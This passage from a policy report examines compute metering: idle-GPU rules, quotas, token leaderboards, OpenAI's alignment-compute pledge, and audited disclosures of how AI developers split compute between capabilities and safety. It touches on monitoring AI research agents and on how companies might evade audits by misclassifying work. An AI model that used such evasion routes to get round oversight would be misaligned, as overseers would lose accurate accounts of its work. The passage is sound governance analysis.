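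Kamatar and colleagues surveyed users of research supercomputers and received 316 responses, though not everyone answered every question. About 73% knew how many node-hours their jobs used, and 70% had tried to reduce them. Only 27% knew how much energy their jobs used, and 30% had tried to reduce it. Users seem to focus on what the centre charges for, but the respondents were volunteers, and a survey can't show that the charge caused the difference.

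The same team tested this with an online game in which players had to finish computing jobs within a limited time and budget, using any of four machines. The researchers randomly assigned players to one of three versions. The first charged for running time, the second charged the same but also showed each job's energy use, and the third used the energy charge. Excluding each player's first attempt left 207 games by 90 people, and the researchers then dropped 15 that ended within a minute.

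| Version | Average energy used (kWh) | Average jobs completed | Energy per job (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge for time | 3,262 | 14.5 | 225 |
| Charge for time, energy shown | 3,142 | 14.9 | 211 |
| Charge for energy | 1,928 | 9.7 | 199 |

Showing players their energy use made no significant difference. The game gave them no reason to save energy, and researchers on real clusters may have little reason to do so either. *HPCClusterScape* (2023), a study of a shared AI cluster, found that researchers often kept improving their models even when their jobs used the hardware less efficiently than average.

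Information is probably more useful when it points to a mistake that the user wants to fix. *Jobstats* (Plazonic, Halverson and Comi, 2023) describes how Princeton University's computing centre emails users whose jobs look wasteful. The centre sent about 17 emails a week about jobs that had left a GPU idle for more than their first hour. One user replied that an efficiency warning had revealed an error that had been in their scripts for about two months, including during some expensive jobs. Plazonic and colleagues believe the system made the clusters more efficient, but they give no before-and-after measurements.

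### Warnings backed by cancellation

Many centres now cancel idle GPU jobs as well as emailing users about them. Princeton University has published software that warns users after about an hour without GPU activity and cancels the job after two hours. The University of Virginia started sending warnings in August 2025 and began cancelling jobs five weeks later, according to its *User Notification and Enforcement*. The University of Florida's *Idle GPU Policy and Guidance* sets the limit on idle time at one hour.

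NVIDIA reports that the share of GPU capacity lost to idle jobs on its internal research clusters fell from about 5.5% to 1% through a combination of measures. The company showed researchers their idle time, helped the teams responsible for most of it, checked for badly configured jobs and automatically ended those that stayed idle. On a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, the same reduction would free about 450.

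NVIDIA writes that visibility alone led teams to behave better, but its figures can't confirm this because it introduced several measures and had no comparison group. Automatic cancellation would have reduced idle time even if no researcher had changed anything.

These rules apply only to chips that sit idle for a long time. NVIDIA reports that jobs using their GPUs inefficiently are more common than jobs leaving them completely idle. The activity reading on a typical dashboard can also be misleading, because it usually shows how much of the time a chip was active, not how much of its capacity was used.

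### Prices and waiting times

In the game, players charged for energy used 41% less of it than those charged for time, but they also completed a third fewer jobs. Their average energy use per job was only about 12% lower, so much of the saving came from doing less work. Kamatar and colleagues concede that they could not give the groups exactly equivalent budgets. But they found that among players who completed the same number of jobs, those charged for energy used less, and for 16 of the 20 jobs, average energy use was lowest in the version with the energy charge. Players mostly chose more efficient machines for the jobs they ran, and were not less likely to run a job because it needed more energy.

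What a centre charges for also affects which machines users choose. Kamatar and colleagues simulated 142,380 jobs whose owners always picked the cheapest machine. The jobs used 328 megawatt-hours under energy charges. Under carbon charges, which included a share of the emissions from making each machine, they used 491 megawatt-hours because older machines became cheaper, but the carbon attributed to them was 29% lower. Unlike the game, which tested how people responded, the simulation assumed perfectly cost-conscious users.

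Waiting times can also influence which resources users request. At George Washington University, users of the Pegasus cluster originally had to reserve whole nodes. Some ran ordinary jobs on GPU nodes because those jobs would start sooner, leaving the GPUs unused. The university then let users request only the cores, memory and GPUs they needed. For 90 days it also accepted jobs in the old format, while staff gave users feedback on the resources they had wasted in the past.

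*Operational Strategies for Non-Disruptive Scheduling Transitions in Production HPC Systems* (MacLachlan, Creech and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPU jobs using the new system waited a median of 3.4 minutes, compared with 81 minutes before the change and 344 minutes for jobs still in the old format. But smaller requests are easier to fit into gaps in the schedule, and the users who switched first may have had smaller jobs anyway. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much the feedback contributed.

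Even with such a large reward, only 39% of the processor jobs in the table of waiting times used the new format, compared with 70% of the GPU jobs. Most users who went back to the old format did so within their first few jobs, and those who used the new format for longer mostly kept using it.

### Quotas that expire

A fixed budget limits total use, but capacity goes unused if a project requests too much. NERSC's *Allocation Reductions* therefore sets out a rule that takes back half the difference between planned and actual use. In its example, a project with 1,000 node-hours planned to use 250 in the first quarter but used only 50, so it loses 100. NLR's *Resource Allocation Reductions* describes similar cuts after each of the first three quarters.

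Such rules might encourage people to run pointless jobs before the deadline. At NERSC, that project could avoid the 100 node-hour cut by running another 200 node-hours of anything. This would leave it worse off if it needs the time later in the year, but not if it expects to have time left over at the end. Halving the penalty therefore removes most of the reason for waste among projects that can use their awards, while still encouraging them to do useful work earlier.

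There is little evidence of how often users rush to spend their awards. *A Workload Analysis of NSF's Innovative HPC Resources Using XDMoD* (2018) found that about 10% of the computing time awarded on supercomputers funded by the US National Science Foundation went unused. At least some researchers let their time expire, but the figure doesn't show how much of the other 90% researchers used just to avoid losing it.

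### Rankings of AI use

Supercomputer users usually have to stay within a budget. At some technology companies in 2026, employees instead had an incentive to use more AI, because colleagues or managers treated heavy use as a sign of productivity.

A Meta employee built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, which tracked token use across more than 85,000 employees. Fortune (2026) reported in April that it listed the top 250 users and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". In May, Fortune reported that total use over 30 days exceeded 60 trillion tokens, or about 23 million a day per employee. Processing that many tokens with a model that has 50 billion active parameters would take about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than half the EU's threshold for training a systemic-risk model. This estimate is only illustrative, because the models' sizes are not public and software can often reuse earlier results for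 repeated text.

The leaderboard disappeared two days after the news broke. A notice on the page said this was because its data had been shared outside the company, and Meta told Fortune that the employee had removed the leaderboard voluntarily.

There is stronger evidence from Amazon that a ranking increased consumption. Its KiroRank dashboard scored employees on their activity on the company's AI coding platform, and some set AI agents to work on pointless tasks to raise their rank. The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*, which relays Financial Times reporting, adds that this drove up the company's cloud costs. Several employees admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated, one after managers said they weren't using AI enough. Amazon's official explanation for ending the leaderboard was that it had achieved its goal of encouraging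 people to use the tools.

These admissions show that some employees ran useless work because someone was counting it, but they do not show how much such work they ran. Neither company published figures from before the ranking began, and both were already pressing staff to use AI. High use is not always wasteful. Meta's chief technology officer said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive as a result.

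Princeton's usage reports also rank research groups by the hours they use, and Plazonic and colleagues mention no one inflating their use. But the reports also show how efficiently each person used the hardware, and users who waste computing time wait longer in a shared queue. Amazon's employees didn't pay for their tokens, so a higher score cost them almost nothing. Fortune reported in July that Uber had spent its whole 2026 AI budget in four months and then capped employees' spending on tokens. The cap makes Uber's system more like a supercomputing centre's.

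### How much applies to a frontier developer?

The people who run a frontier developer's cluster are in much the same position as those who run a supercomputing centre. They assign chips to teams that want more than they can have, and they can refuse or stop a job. Google already tracks internal use in a common unit that represents the same computing power on any of its machines, according to Kamatar and colleagues. Prices and quotas could plausibly influence its research teams as they do academic users, although teams under the same management can more easily negotiate a larger budget.

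Managers are unlikely to stop the company's most important training run just because one team's balance has run out. Even CSCS, a public centre, moved extra nodes to the Apertus project to meet release deadlines. A large run is also hard to move once it has started, so engineers mostly can't switch to a more efficient machine, which was the main response in Kamatar and colleagues' game. Rules against idle GPUs would add little, because engineers will usually notice if a run on thousands of chips stops for an hour.

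Someone outside the company has much less control. A cloud provider can enforce a quota on a developer that rents its chips, but it loses revenue by doing so. A regulator that only receives reports about a cluster the developer owns can't refuse a job or change its priority. The regulator is most like the researchers who showed players their energy use without charging for it, which had no significant effect. If the regulator published companies' figures side by side, the token leaderboards would be a closer comparison, though a developer pays for its own compute and so has a stronger reason not to waste it.

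## Can metering show how an AI company divides its compute?

Managers at a frontier developer decide how many chips go to research, customers and safety work, and outsiders learn very little about those decisions. The training total that the EU requires doesn't reveal them, because it covers a single model and, under the Commission's guidelines, leaves out scaling experiments and failed runs. A company could report 10^26 FLOP for a model and use several times as much on experiments in the same year without breaking any rule.

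Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, of which about $5 billion went to research and development. The final training runs of released models took a minority of that $5 billion, and most of the rest went to experiments and unreleased models. The estimate relies partly on press reports, so the split is rough.

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. At most 27% of that went to serving paying customers, and Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% went to training, research and internal use. A year earlier the figures were 44% and about 51%. The 66% doesn't separate final training runs from experiments, or safety work from work on more capable models. Anthropic describes its compute as a single resource shared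 by all workloads, so an inspector couldn't work out the split by counting the machines in each building.

A compute allocation disclosure would directly report how a company divides its compute. Companies have the records to produce one, but they would have to agree on what to count and let someone check the disclosure.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years to ensuring that AI systems much smarter than people act as their developers intend. It set up a team called Superalignment for this work and dissolved it in May 2024. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that its compute had never come close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for GPUs.

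The wording leaves the amount of compute open. Suppose a company had secured 100,000 chips when it made such a promise. It could give alignment researchers 20,000 chips for all four years, which is 80,000 chip-years. It could also read the promise as a fifth of one year's capacity spread over four years, which is 5,000 chips at a time. "Secured" might or might not include chips the company had ordered but not received.

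The pledge also becomes a smaller share of the company's compute as the company grows, because it refers to the compute secured by 2023. Epoch AI's Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's compute spending triples each year. If its capacity grew at the same rate, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be less than 1% of the total by 2026.

OpenAI's scheduler logs could show how many GPU-hours the Superalignment team used, but that wouldn't settle the dispute over its compute promise. OpenAI promised the compute for work on a problem rather than to a particular team, so it could count alignment work elsewhere in the company. Some critics would reject much of that work as too focused on current products. Read literally, the promise also allowed OpenAI to leave most of the compute use until 2027. Metering would have been useful only if OpenAI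 had first specified the unit, the total, the schedule and the kind of work that qualified.

### From job logs to a published breakdown

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (November 2026), Dean and Larsen propose slowing AI development, which supporters call "pacing", by moving compute away from research that makes models more capable. To check compliance, they would have each company account for all its compute in GPU-hours.

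The company first logs every job's GPU-hours, chip type, time and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, it also records the code and datasets. For inference, it records the model, the number of tokens, whether the output feeds into training and, unless the customer's contract forbids keeping their data, the text itself. Where a contract does forbid it, an auditor would have to judge the work without reading the text.

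The entries also link to each other. The entry for an experiment launched by an AI agent links to that agent, and the entry for a monitoring job links to the jobs it monitors. These links matter because people no longer start every job themselves. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. The log may be the only place an auditor can find out what one of these agents' jobs was for.

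The company then converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. The choice of conversion can change the shares a lot when different work runs on different hardware. Suppose a company does research on 100,000 H100s and serves customers on 100,000 older A100s. Serving customers takes 50% of the unconverted GPU-hours. It takes 24% if the conversion uses NVIDIA's 16-bit peak speeds for both chips, and 14% if it uses the H100's 8-bit peak instead. Dean and Larsen would require companies to publish their conversion ratios, but a reader would also need the number of each type of chip to recalculate the shares.

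AI systems and human reviewers then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Capabilities work mainly includes experiments on algorithms and data, producing or filtering training data, training more capable models, and any internal inference that supports these. The company also estimates its idle compute, such as spare chips kept ready to replace broken ones, downtime, and new racks not yet in use.

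Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with the following example, which doesn't describe a real company:

| Use of compute | Share in the example |
|---|---|
| Serving customers, output not used for training | 19% |
| Serving customers, output later used for training | 2% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Capabilities R&D | 64% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

In the headline figure for this company, capabilities R&D takes 66% of compute, apparently because that share includes the 2% of customer use that feeds back into training. In a second example, of a company under a slowdown, capabilities R&D takes 20% and serving customers 51%.

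The company would publish its breakdown regularly, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of its non-capabilities projects, for instance 30, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If 10% of the compute under that heading were really capabilities work, a sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9^30) of including some of it. If only 2% were, the chance would drop to 45%. Readers would also have to recognise it as capabilities work from the company's own description.

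Finally, a third-party auditor checks the disclosure. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish it through a channel with penalties for false statements. They suggest starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and moving to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation as soon as possible. California's penalties would be a weak deterrent, because the maximum of $1 million per violation is less than Anthropic spends on compute in 15 minutes, going by You's figure of nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Financial disclosures look more promising, and Anthropic's filing for its listing already contains part of the breakdown.

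### What counts as capabilities work?

Classification is probably the hardest step, because it requires judging what a piece of research is for or what it might lead to. The other steps mostly use records that companies already keep.

For Dean and Larsen, work counts as capabilities work if it makes models more capable at all, even if it also makes them safer. They concede that a crisp definition is difficult and think the exact wording matters little, as long as companies can't use the compute outside this category to make large gains in capabilities. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to draw the line more carefully. They want a definition with three properties:

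- limiting the compute for capabilities activities should substantially slow AI progress;
- this should remain true if companies adjust or relabel their work to avoid the category;
- reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given activity.

Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet all three. Westover and Sheffield still prefer to exempt some work so that companies can use compute to improve safety and customers can keep access to AI. They would rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI, and they disregard activities that use little compute. If their definition proves too hard to apply, they suggest dropping the exemptions for narrow safety work, narrow product development or both.

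Auditors could follow these principles and still disagree. The following cases are hypothetical:

| Work | Why an auditor might count it | Why an auditor might not |
|---|---|---|
| Studying a model's inner workings to detect deception | Researchers may also find and fix flaws that limit its abilities | The aim is to catch a dangerous behaviour |
| Building a test of how well models can hack | Another team could use the test to train a model | The test itself changes no model |
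| Making a model cheaper to run | Internal research agents become cheaper too | Customers get the same model at a lower price |
| Monitoring AI agents that do research | The company can run more agents once it can supervise them | The monitor adds nothing to a model's abilities |
| Storing customers' conversations | The company may train on them months later | The compute served a customer at the time |

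An auditor who prefers to overcount would include the work in most of these cases. The last case is harder because the answer can change after the company publishes its disclosures. A company that decides in June to train on conversations from January would have to revise the disclosures it made in January.

The preference for overcounting also puts some safety research at risk. If a limit applies to capabilities work, safety research with useful side effects has to compete for the same chips as the company's most profitable experiments, and managers may well drop it. A narrower definition would protect that research but would give every team a reason to describe its work as safety research.

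Anthropic's published figures depend on the rule used to classify work as safety or capabilities. Soni reports that in a sample week in July, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work, and 12% for research carried out by AI itself. Anthropic called the figures conservative because it classified work as capabilities work if it advanced safety and capabilities equally. But work with a large safety benefit and a small capabilities benefit presumably counted as safety work. Dean and Larsen's rule would count it as capabilities work, so the 6% could be lower under their rule.

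AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a way to avoid much of this. The group expects most research to mix safety and capabilities, and doubts that a regulator could separate the two. It would instead require companies to use a minimum share of their compute for research that they publish, including the code and results. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. An auditor would then mainly have to check that the company had published the work.

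Requiring companies to publish their safety research is easier to enforce, but it could make the research less useful. Companies would avoid experimenting on their best models and production code if they had to publish the details. The AI Futures Project would therefore allow some exceptions and start by requiring companies to spend at least about 5% of their compute on safety research, a share low enough to do little harm if they spent all of it on capabilities instead.

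### How accurate would an audit be?

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method could verify a slowdown, because a binding limit would give companies a strong reason to understate their capabilities work. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies were under significant pressure to understate that work. This is their own estimate for a system they designed, and they based it on an analysis of how companies might get around the measurements and how well auditors could respond, rather than on an audit of a working AI company.

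An error of this size would matter much more for a limit than for a disclosure. If it means six percentage points of all compute, a company that reported 66% for capabilities R&D might really use 72%, and the public would still have a good idea of its priorities. But a company with a limit of 20% could use 26%, which is 30% over the limit. If it means 6% of the reported capabilities figure, the company with the 20% limit could reach only 21.2%.

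The AI Futures Project has suggested much tighter limits. In one version, companies would use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and at least 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities. An error of six percentage points would be larger than that entire allowance. On the cluster of 100,000 H100s from the earlier residual accounting example, 6% of 90 days' output is about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly twice the EU threshold.

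Dean and Larsen write that some of the error could arise without explicit deception, as teams adjust to whatever the measurement rewards. Teams might do work on other companies' chips or misclassify research, so they recommend that companies state in their reports that they do neither. A chief executive who has to sign such a statement may first want proof from the company's own staff, and this internal check could be more effective than another outside one.

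### Do all limits on research need a breakdown?

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly all limits on the inputs to AI research require verified disclosures of how a company divides its compute, except for measures as extreme as switching off the chips. This is obvious for a limit on research compute, but Lifland extends the argument to rules that don't mention compute, such as a rule that a company must wait before using a new model internally. A company could break almost any such rule by using chips that nobody monitors, so an auditor has to know that the visible chips are doing what the company claims and that there are no hidden ones.

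Lifland has only medium confidence in this argument. The others who propose such disclosures are not really independent support for it, since Larsen gave feedback on both Lifland's argument and Westover and Sheffield's definition.

The argument is strong on the need for an inventory of chips and a record of their use. It is weaker on the need to divide that use into categories, as some other possible limits show:

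- **A ban on large training runs.** Power readings can reveal the rhythm of a training run, and slow links between small groups of chips can make one impractical. An inspector would need to know where all the chips are, but not how much compute goes to safety research.
- **A delay before internal use.** The AI Futures Project suggests letting companies use only models that are at least nine months old for AI research. An auditor would have to identify which models the research agents run on and which of their tasks count as research, but would not need the shares.
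- **A limit on research staff.** A regulator could check this hypothetical rule from payroll records. However, AI agents on undeclared chips could replace the missing researchers, so Lifland's point about hidden compute still applies.

The AI Futures Project also suggests that a limit on compute shares might not need a full technical audit. Employee interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough if the government imposed harsh penalties, although the project would prefer auditors with extensive access.

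A regulator needs a breakdown of compute by purpose if it wants to slow research itself. Lifland argues that delaying only the large training runs would let a company accumulate better algorithms in the meantime. The company could apply them all at once when its next run was approved, and a rival could steal them before then. To slow algorithmic progress, a regulator would have to limit experiments, and so to distinguish them from the company's other computation.

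It isn't clear how well such a limit would work. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute needed to develop each. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow this kind of progress dramatically. But among innovations that needed significant resources, the compute requirement doubled every year, so a limit could have more effect in the future. It could also restrict AI agents that do research, since Dean and Larsen count those agents' inference as capabilities work.

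A limit on the *share* of compute also allows more compute as a company grows. Cutting the share for capabilities R&D from 66% to 20% would at first reduce that compute to less than a third of its original amount. But Anthropic's spending on compute grows fourfold a year (You), and if its capacity grew at that rate, 20% of the new total would match the original amount after about ten months. With a limit of 5%, this would take about 22 months. A regulator would therefore need to know the total as well as the percentages, and might have to lower the limit every year.

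The AI Futures Project also has reservations about a constant share because it expects most of the delay to come early, while AI systems are still relatively weak, and thinks a delay would be more valuable later. It would prefer a system based on independent assessments of each company's risk, if these could be done well. Its main argument for compute limits is that they are quantitative, easier to verify, and the same for every company, so a government can't easily use them to punish a company it dislikes.

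### Disclosure without a slowdown

Outsiders could use a breakdown of a company's compute even if nobody limited how the company used it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 measures of how far AI systems have taken over AI research, and one of them is how compute is distributed. If a company shifted compute towards internal inference, especially relative to inference for customers, its own models might be doing more of the research. Growth in the number of customers would raise customer inference too, so comparing internal and customer inference helps to separate automation from ordinary expansion.

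This version needs simpler categories. Chan and colleagues, who proposed the measure, divide compute into pre-training, mid-training, post-training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and external deployment. These categories mostly describe what a job does, so an auditor doesn't need to decide whether a study of deception might one day improve a model. Software could label jobs when staff submit them to the cluster, and a separate program could sort the logs of internal AI agents. But companies organise their research differently, so their figures might not be comparable. The shares can also change for unrelated reasons, such as a more efficient training method or pressure from investors to serve more customers.

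The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, supports more transparency but is unsure whether a slowdown would do more good than harm. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want companies to publish information on their progress towards automating research. A breakdown of compute would count as such information, although they do not propose a specific format. If a slowdown became necessary, they would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to safety or to wider use of existing AI. Checking whether a company had done so would require knowing how it had divided its resources before.

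Anthropic has partly disclosed how it divides its compute. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives the safety shares for its sample week, along with measures of how much research AI performs and how well people oversee AI agents. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Anthropic also plans to let independent evaluators from several organisations access its internal systems and data and monitor these measures.

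Press accounts differ on what the 6% measures. Soni describes it as the share of AI research compute that went to safety work. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes 6 to 12% of Anthropic's computing resources as going to safety monitoring. If research took about two-thirds of all compute, as in the first half of the year, 6% of research compute would be about 4% of the total. Monitoring is also only one kind of safety work. A standard table of uses would make such mix-ups less likely.

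### Secrecy, cost and hidden capacity

Companies have good commercial reasons to keep the division of their compute private. Chan and colleagues rate this information as highly sensitive because it reveals how much compute a company has and how productively its researchers use it. They note that many frontier developers stopped publishing even their pre-training compute in 2024. They recommend that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish only totals for the whole industry. This would protect the companies, but the public could not tell which of them devoted the least compute to safety.

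Fist and colleagues consider the commercial concerns manageable. They argue that competitors in the United States and China probably already know most of the industry-level technical figures, and that the public's interest in knowing how far a company has automated its research outweighs the company's interest in secrecy. Even so, they don't want a law requiring companies to publish this information, and would reserve legal duties for matters such as risk management and incidents.

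The burden is harder to judge. Much of the logging already exists, but classification and auditing would be new work. Describing 30 projects every two weeks would alone mean 780 descriptions a year, though many large projects would appear repeatedly. The auditors would also see some of the company's most valuable research. A quarterly report with a few broad categories would take much less work and would probably be enough to inform the public, but it would be too slow to enforce a limit.

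Compute outside the company's own records is a problem for both purposes. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta together probably used less than half. That leaves a lot of capacity that could in principle do work for these developers without appearing in their logs.

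Outside estimates can help check a company's reported total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a method for estimating the compute that each of five leading developers uses, including rented chips. If a company disclosed far less compute than such an estimate, an auditor would have reason to ask about the difference. The estimates are unlikely to be accurate enough to reveal a few per cent of missing capacity, which an auditor would have a better chance of finding by checking the company's payments to its suppliers.

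The political obstacles may be larger than the technical ones. Lifland presents disclosures as a first step towards pacing, so people who oppose a slowdown have a reason to oppose measurement too. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation and a broader slowdown in September, President Trump rejected new rules and called fears about AI's risks "a hoax", according to Ghaffary. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that companies would pace AI safely on their own, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg favoured independent evaluators and advisers. None of them was responding to the November proposal.

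The FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill in Congress, would require developers to report confidentially to the Commerce Department on catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The duties that Fist and colleagues list from the bill cover risk assessments and safety incidents, not how developers divide their compute. A company could therefore tell the government that its internal use of AI was safe without saying how much of its compute went to that use.

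## Does being measured change what AI developers do?

No known study isolates the effect of compute measurement on an AI developer's behaviour. Researchers who studied the measurement of household electricity, water and industrial emissions usually found that the measured quantity fell. But the measurement nearly always came with a price, a comparison or a public audience, and these probably explain more of the fall than the measurement itself.

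A measurement can affect behaviour in at least four ways. Users may learn something from it, such as that a machine runs all night for no reason. They may have to pay for each unit. Other people may see the figure and think better or worse of them. Or the figure may exceed a threshold that triggers a legal duty or limit.

### What would a frontier developer learn?

A frontier AI developer would probably learn very little about its total compute from being measured, because frontier companies already track it to control costs. Erben and colleagues note that compute rises with the money a developer spends, so its financial accounts also provide a rough measure of compute.

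Developers already pay for their chips and electricity, so a regulator that measured their compute would not add a new price. Knowing the cost doesn't necessarily limit use. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month.

The argument is weaker for how a company divides its compute. Managers can know exactly how much they spend on compute without knowing what share went to safety research, and even NVIDIA found idle GPUs to reclaim on its own research clusters. A company that sorted its jobs by purpose for the first time might well find something it wanted to change. But if developers already track their totals as closely as they seem to, measurement can change the total only if outsiders see the number or it carries consequences.

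### Letters about electricity

The best evidence on how information changes behaviour when prices stay the same comes from letters that a US company called Opower sent to households. Each letter compared the household's energy use with its neighbours' and suggested ways to save. Allcott (2011), in *Social norms and energy conservation*, analysed randomised trials with 600,000 households, only some of which received the letters. The average programme reduced energy use by 2.0%, about as much as a short-run rise of 11 to 20% in the price of electricity would have. J-PAL's *Opower*, a summary by a research centre specialising in randomised trials, gives a range of 1.4 to 3.3% across twelve utilities. The average saving was 0.62 kilowatt-hours a day, roughly what a 60-watt bulb uses in ten hours.

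All these households already had a meter and a bill, whether or not they received letters. The trials therefore tested the effect of the letter, which combined a figure, a comparison and advice, not the effect of having a meter. They didn't test the effect of publicity either, because each household received its own letter.

The effect depended on repetition. Allcott and Rogers (2012), in *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions*, found that households cut their energy use within days of each of the first few letters, but that these early responses faded quickly. Allcott's 2009 working paper, on an earlier trial with 80,000 Minnesota households, also found that the effect decayed among those sent letters only quarterly. Habits did form eventually. According to J-PAL, households whose letters stopped after two years kept saving about 2%, while those still receiving them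 saved 50 to 60% more than that.

### Water meters before the water bill

In 2010, Southern Water, a utility in south-east England, began installing more than 400,000 compulsory meters. The households had previously paid a fixed amount based on the value of their home, so an extra litre cost them nothing. Ornaghi and Tonin (2019), in *The effects of the universal metering programme on water consumption*, followed 167,976 of these households and controlled for weather and season using about 533,000 others that already had meters. Average use fell by 22% in about two years, from 403 to 312 litres a day.

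The timing partly separates the effect of the meter from the effect of the price. Households stayed on their old fixed charge for about three months after installation, then moved to the metered tariff. They received a letter about their consumption three months after that, and their first metered bill another three months later. By the last month before the new tariff, when no household was paying by the litre or had received the letter, average use had already fallen by 62 litres a day, about two-thirds of the eventual fall of 91 litres.

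Some of those 62 litres may be a response to the coming charge rather than to being measured. Households knew about the charge, and Ornaghi and Tonin suggest that some changed their habits in advance because such changes take time. The differences between households support this. Ornaghi and Tonin predicted from each household's characteristics whether the new tariff would raise or lower its bill. Before the tariff began, those who stood to pay more had already cut their use by about 20%, and those who stood to pay less by about 10%. Two years after installation, the figures were 32% and 9%. If being measured were the main cause, the two groups should have responded more alike, although the households that stood to pay more were also larger and had more water use to cut.

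The 10% cut by households that stood to gain is harder to explain, since they had less reason to worry about the bill. But they too would soon pay for each litre, and Southern Water ran a communications effort alongside its meters. *The Customer Impact of Universal Metering Programmes* (2013), a study for CCW, the body that represents water customers, looked at how those communications affected households. The meter alone may therefore have had some effect, but the trial gives no reliable figure for it.

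A compute meter could have a similar early effect if developers expected a tax or limit to follow. They might change their plans when a government introduced the meter, or when it announced the plan to do so. A study that measured changes only from the date the tax or limit took effect would then miss part of the response.

### Emissions figures that were already public

The UK's rule on greenhouse gas emissions is a closer comparison, because it applied to companies and required them only to report. Since 2013, UK-incorporated listed companies have had to state their emissions in their annual reports. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared these companies with listed companies in other EU countries between 2009 and 2018. It subtracted the change in emissions at the other companies from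 the change at the UK companies. On this measure, the rule reduced emissions by about 8%, with no significant change in the UK companies' gross margins.

Measurement can't explain this result, because the researchers used emissions from plants in the EU's carbon trading system, which already had to measure their emissions, have them verified and report them to a public register. Before 2013, anyone could have added up the emissions from a company's plants. More than two-thirds of the UK companies had also been disclosing information voluntarily through the Carbon Disclosure Project. The new rule put a single total in the annual report, where customers, employees and investors would see it, and Downar and colleagues think this worked by exposing companies to public shame.

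The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. An earlier version of Downar and colleagues' paper put it at 14 to 18%. Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, estimated about 16% for the same rule, using companies' voluntary disclosures and private estimates instead of the verified register. Carbon prices also complicate the comparison, because UK power producers paid a charge during the same years on top of the EU carbon price that both groups paid. UK companies also had to start reporting on other environmental matters, and Downar and colleagues can't rule out that this contributed.

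The United States began requiring large industrial plants to report their emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency. According to Downar and colleagues, Tomar (2019) found that this rule also led to a significant reduction in emissions. But Tomar had to estimate the plants' emissions before the rule because they had not reported them. Reporting and disclosure apparently began together, so the US result is less useful for working out which of them mattered.

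### Why these results are a weak guide to AI companies

An average over hundreds of thousands of households can be very precise and still describe few of them well. Ornaghi and Tonin estimate that water use fell by 56 litres a day at the median, well below the average fall of 91 litres, because heavy users cut back most. An average over five or ten AI companies would not be meaningful, because one company's decision to build a new data centre could outweigh everything the others did in response to a rule.

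The growth of AI would also hide any effect of this size. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that global AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, using 8% less compute because of a rule would set a developer back only about 25 days. A 2% reduction, like the one from the electricity letters, would set it back six days, and ordinary delays in chip deliveries could easily be longer.

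Downar and colleagues' explanation for the UK companies also depends on customers, employees and investors disliking emissions. Investors in an AI company may instead see a large amount of compute as a sign of strength, and Meta announced its purchase of 350,000 H100s without any law requiring it. Publishing each company's total could therefore encourage companies to use more, as token leaderboards at technology companies apparently did with employees. Publishing the share of compute that goes to safety research seems more likely to have the effect a regulator wants, because few people would think worse of a company for a high figure.

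Hardly anyone outside the company sees the compute figure reported under the AI Act. Downar and colleagues cite Hombach and Sellhorn (2019), who list conditions under which a reporting rule tends to change behaviour. One is that the rule gives the public new information or makes existing information easier to find. Notifications to the Commission do neither, so the pressure that apparently reduced UK emissions is mostly missing. Any change in what developers do is more likely to come from the threshold itself.

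### Staying just below a threshold

Writers on compute thresholds predict four responses, each of which would leave a trace that could also have an ordinary cause:

| Response | Trace in the data | Other possible cause |
|---|---|---|
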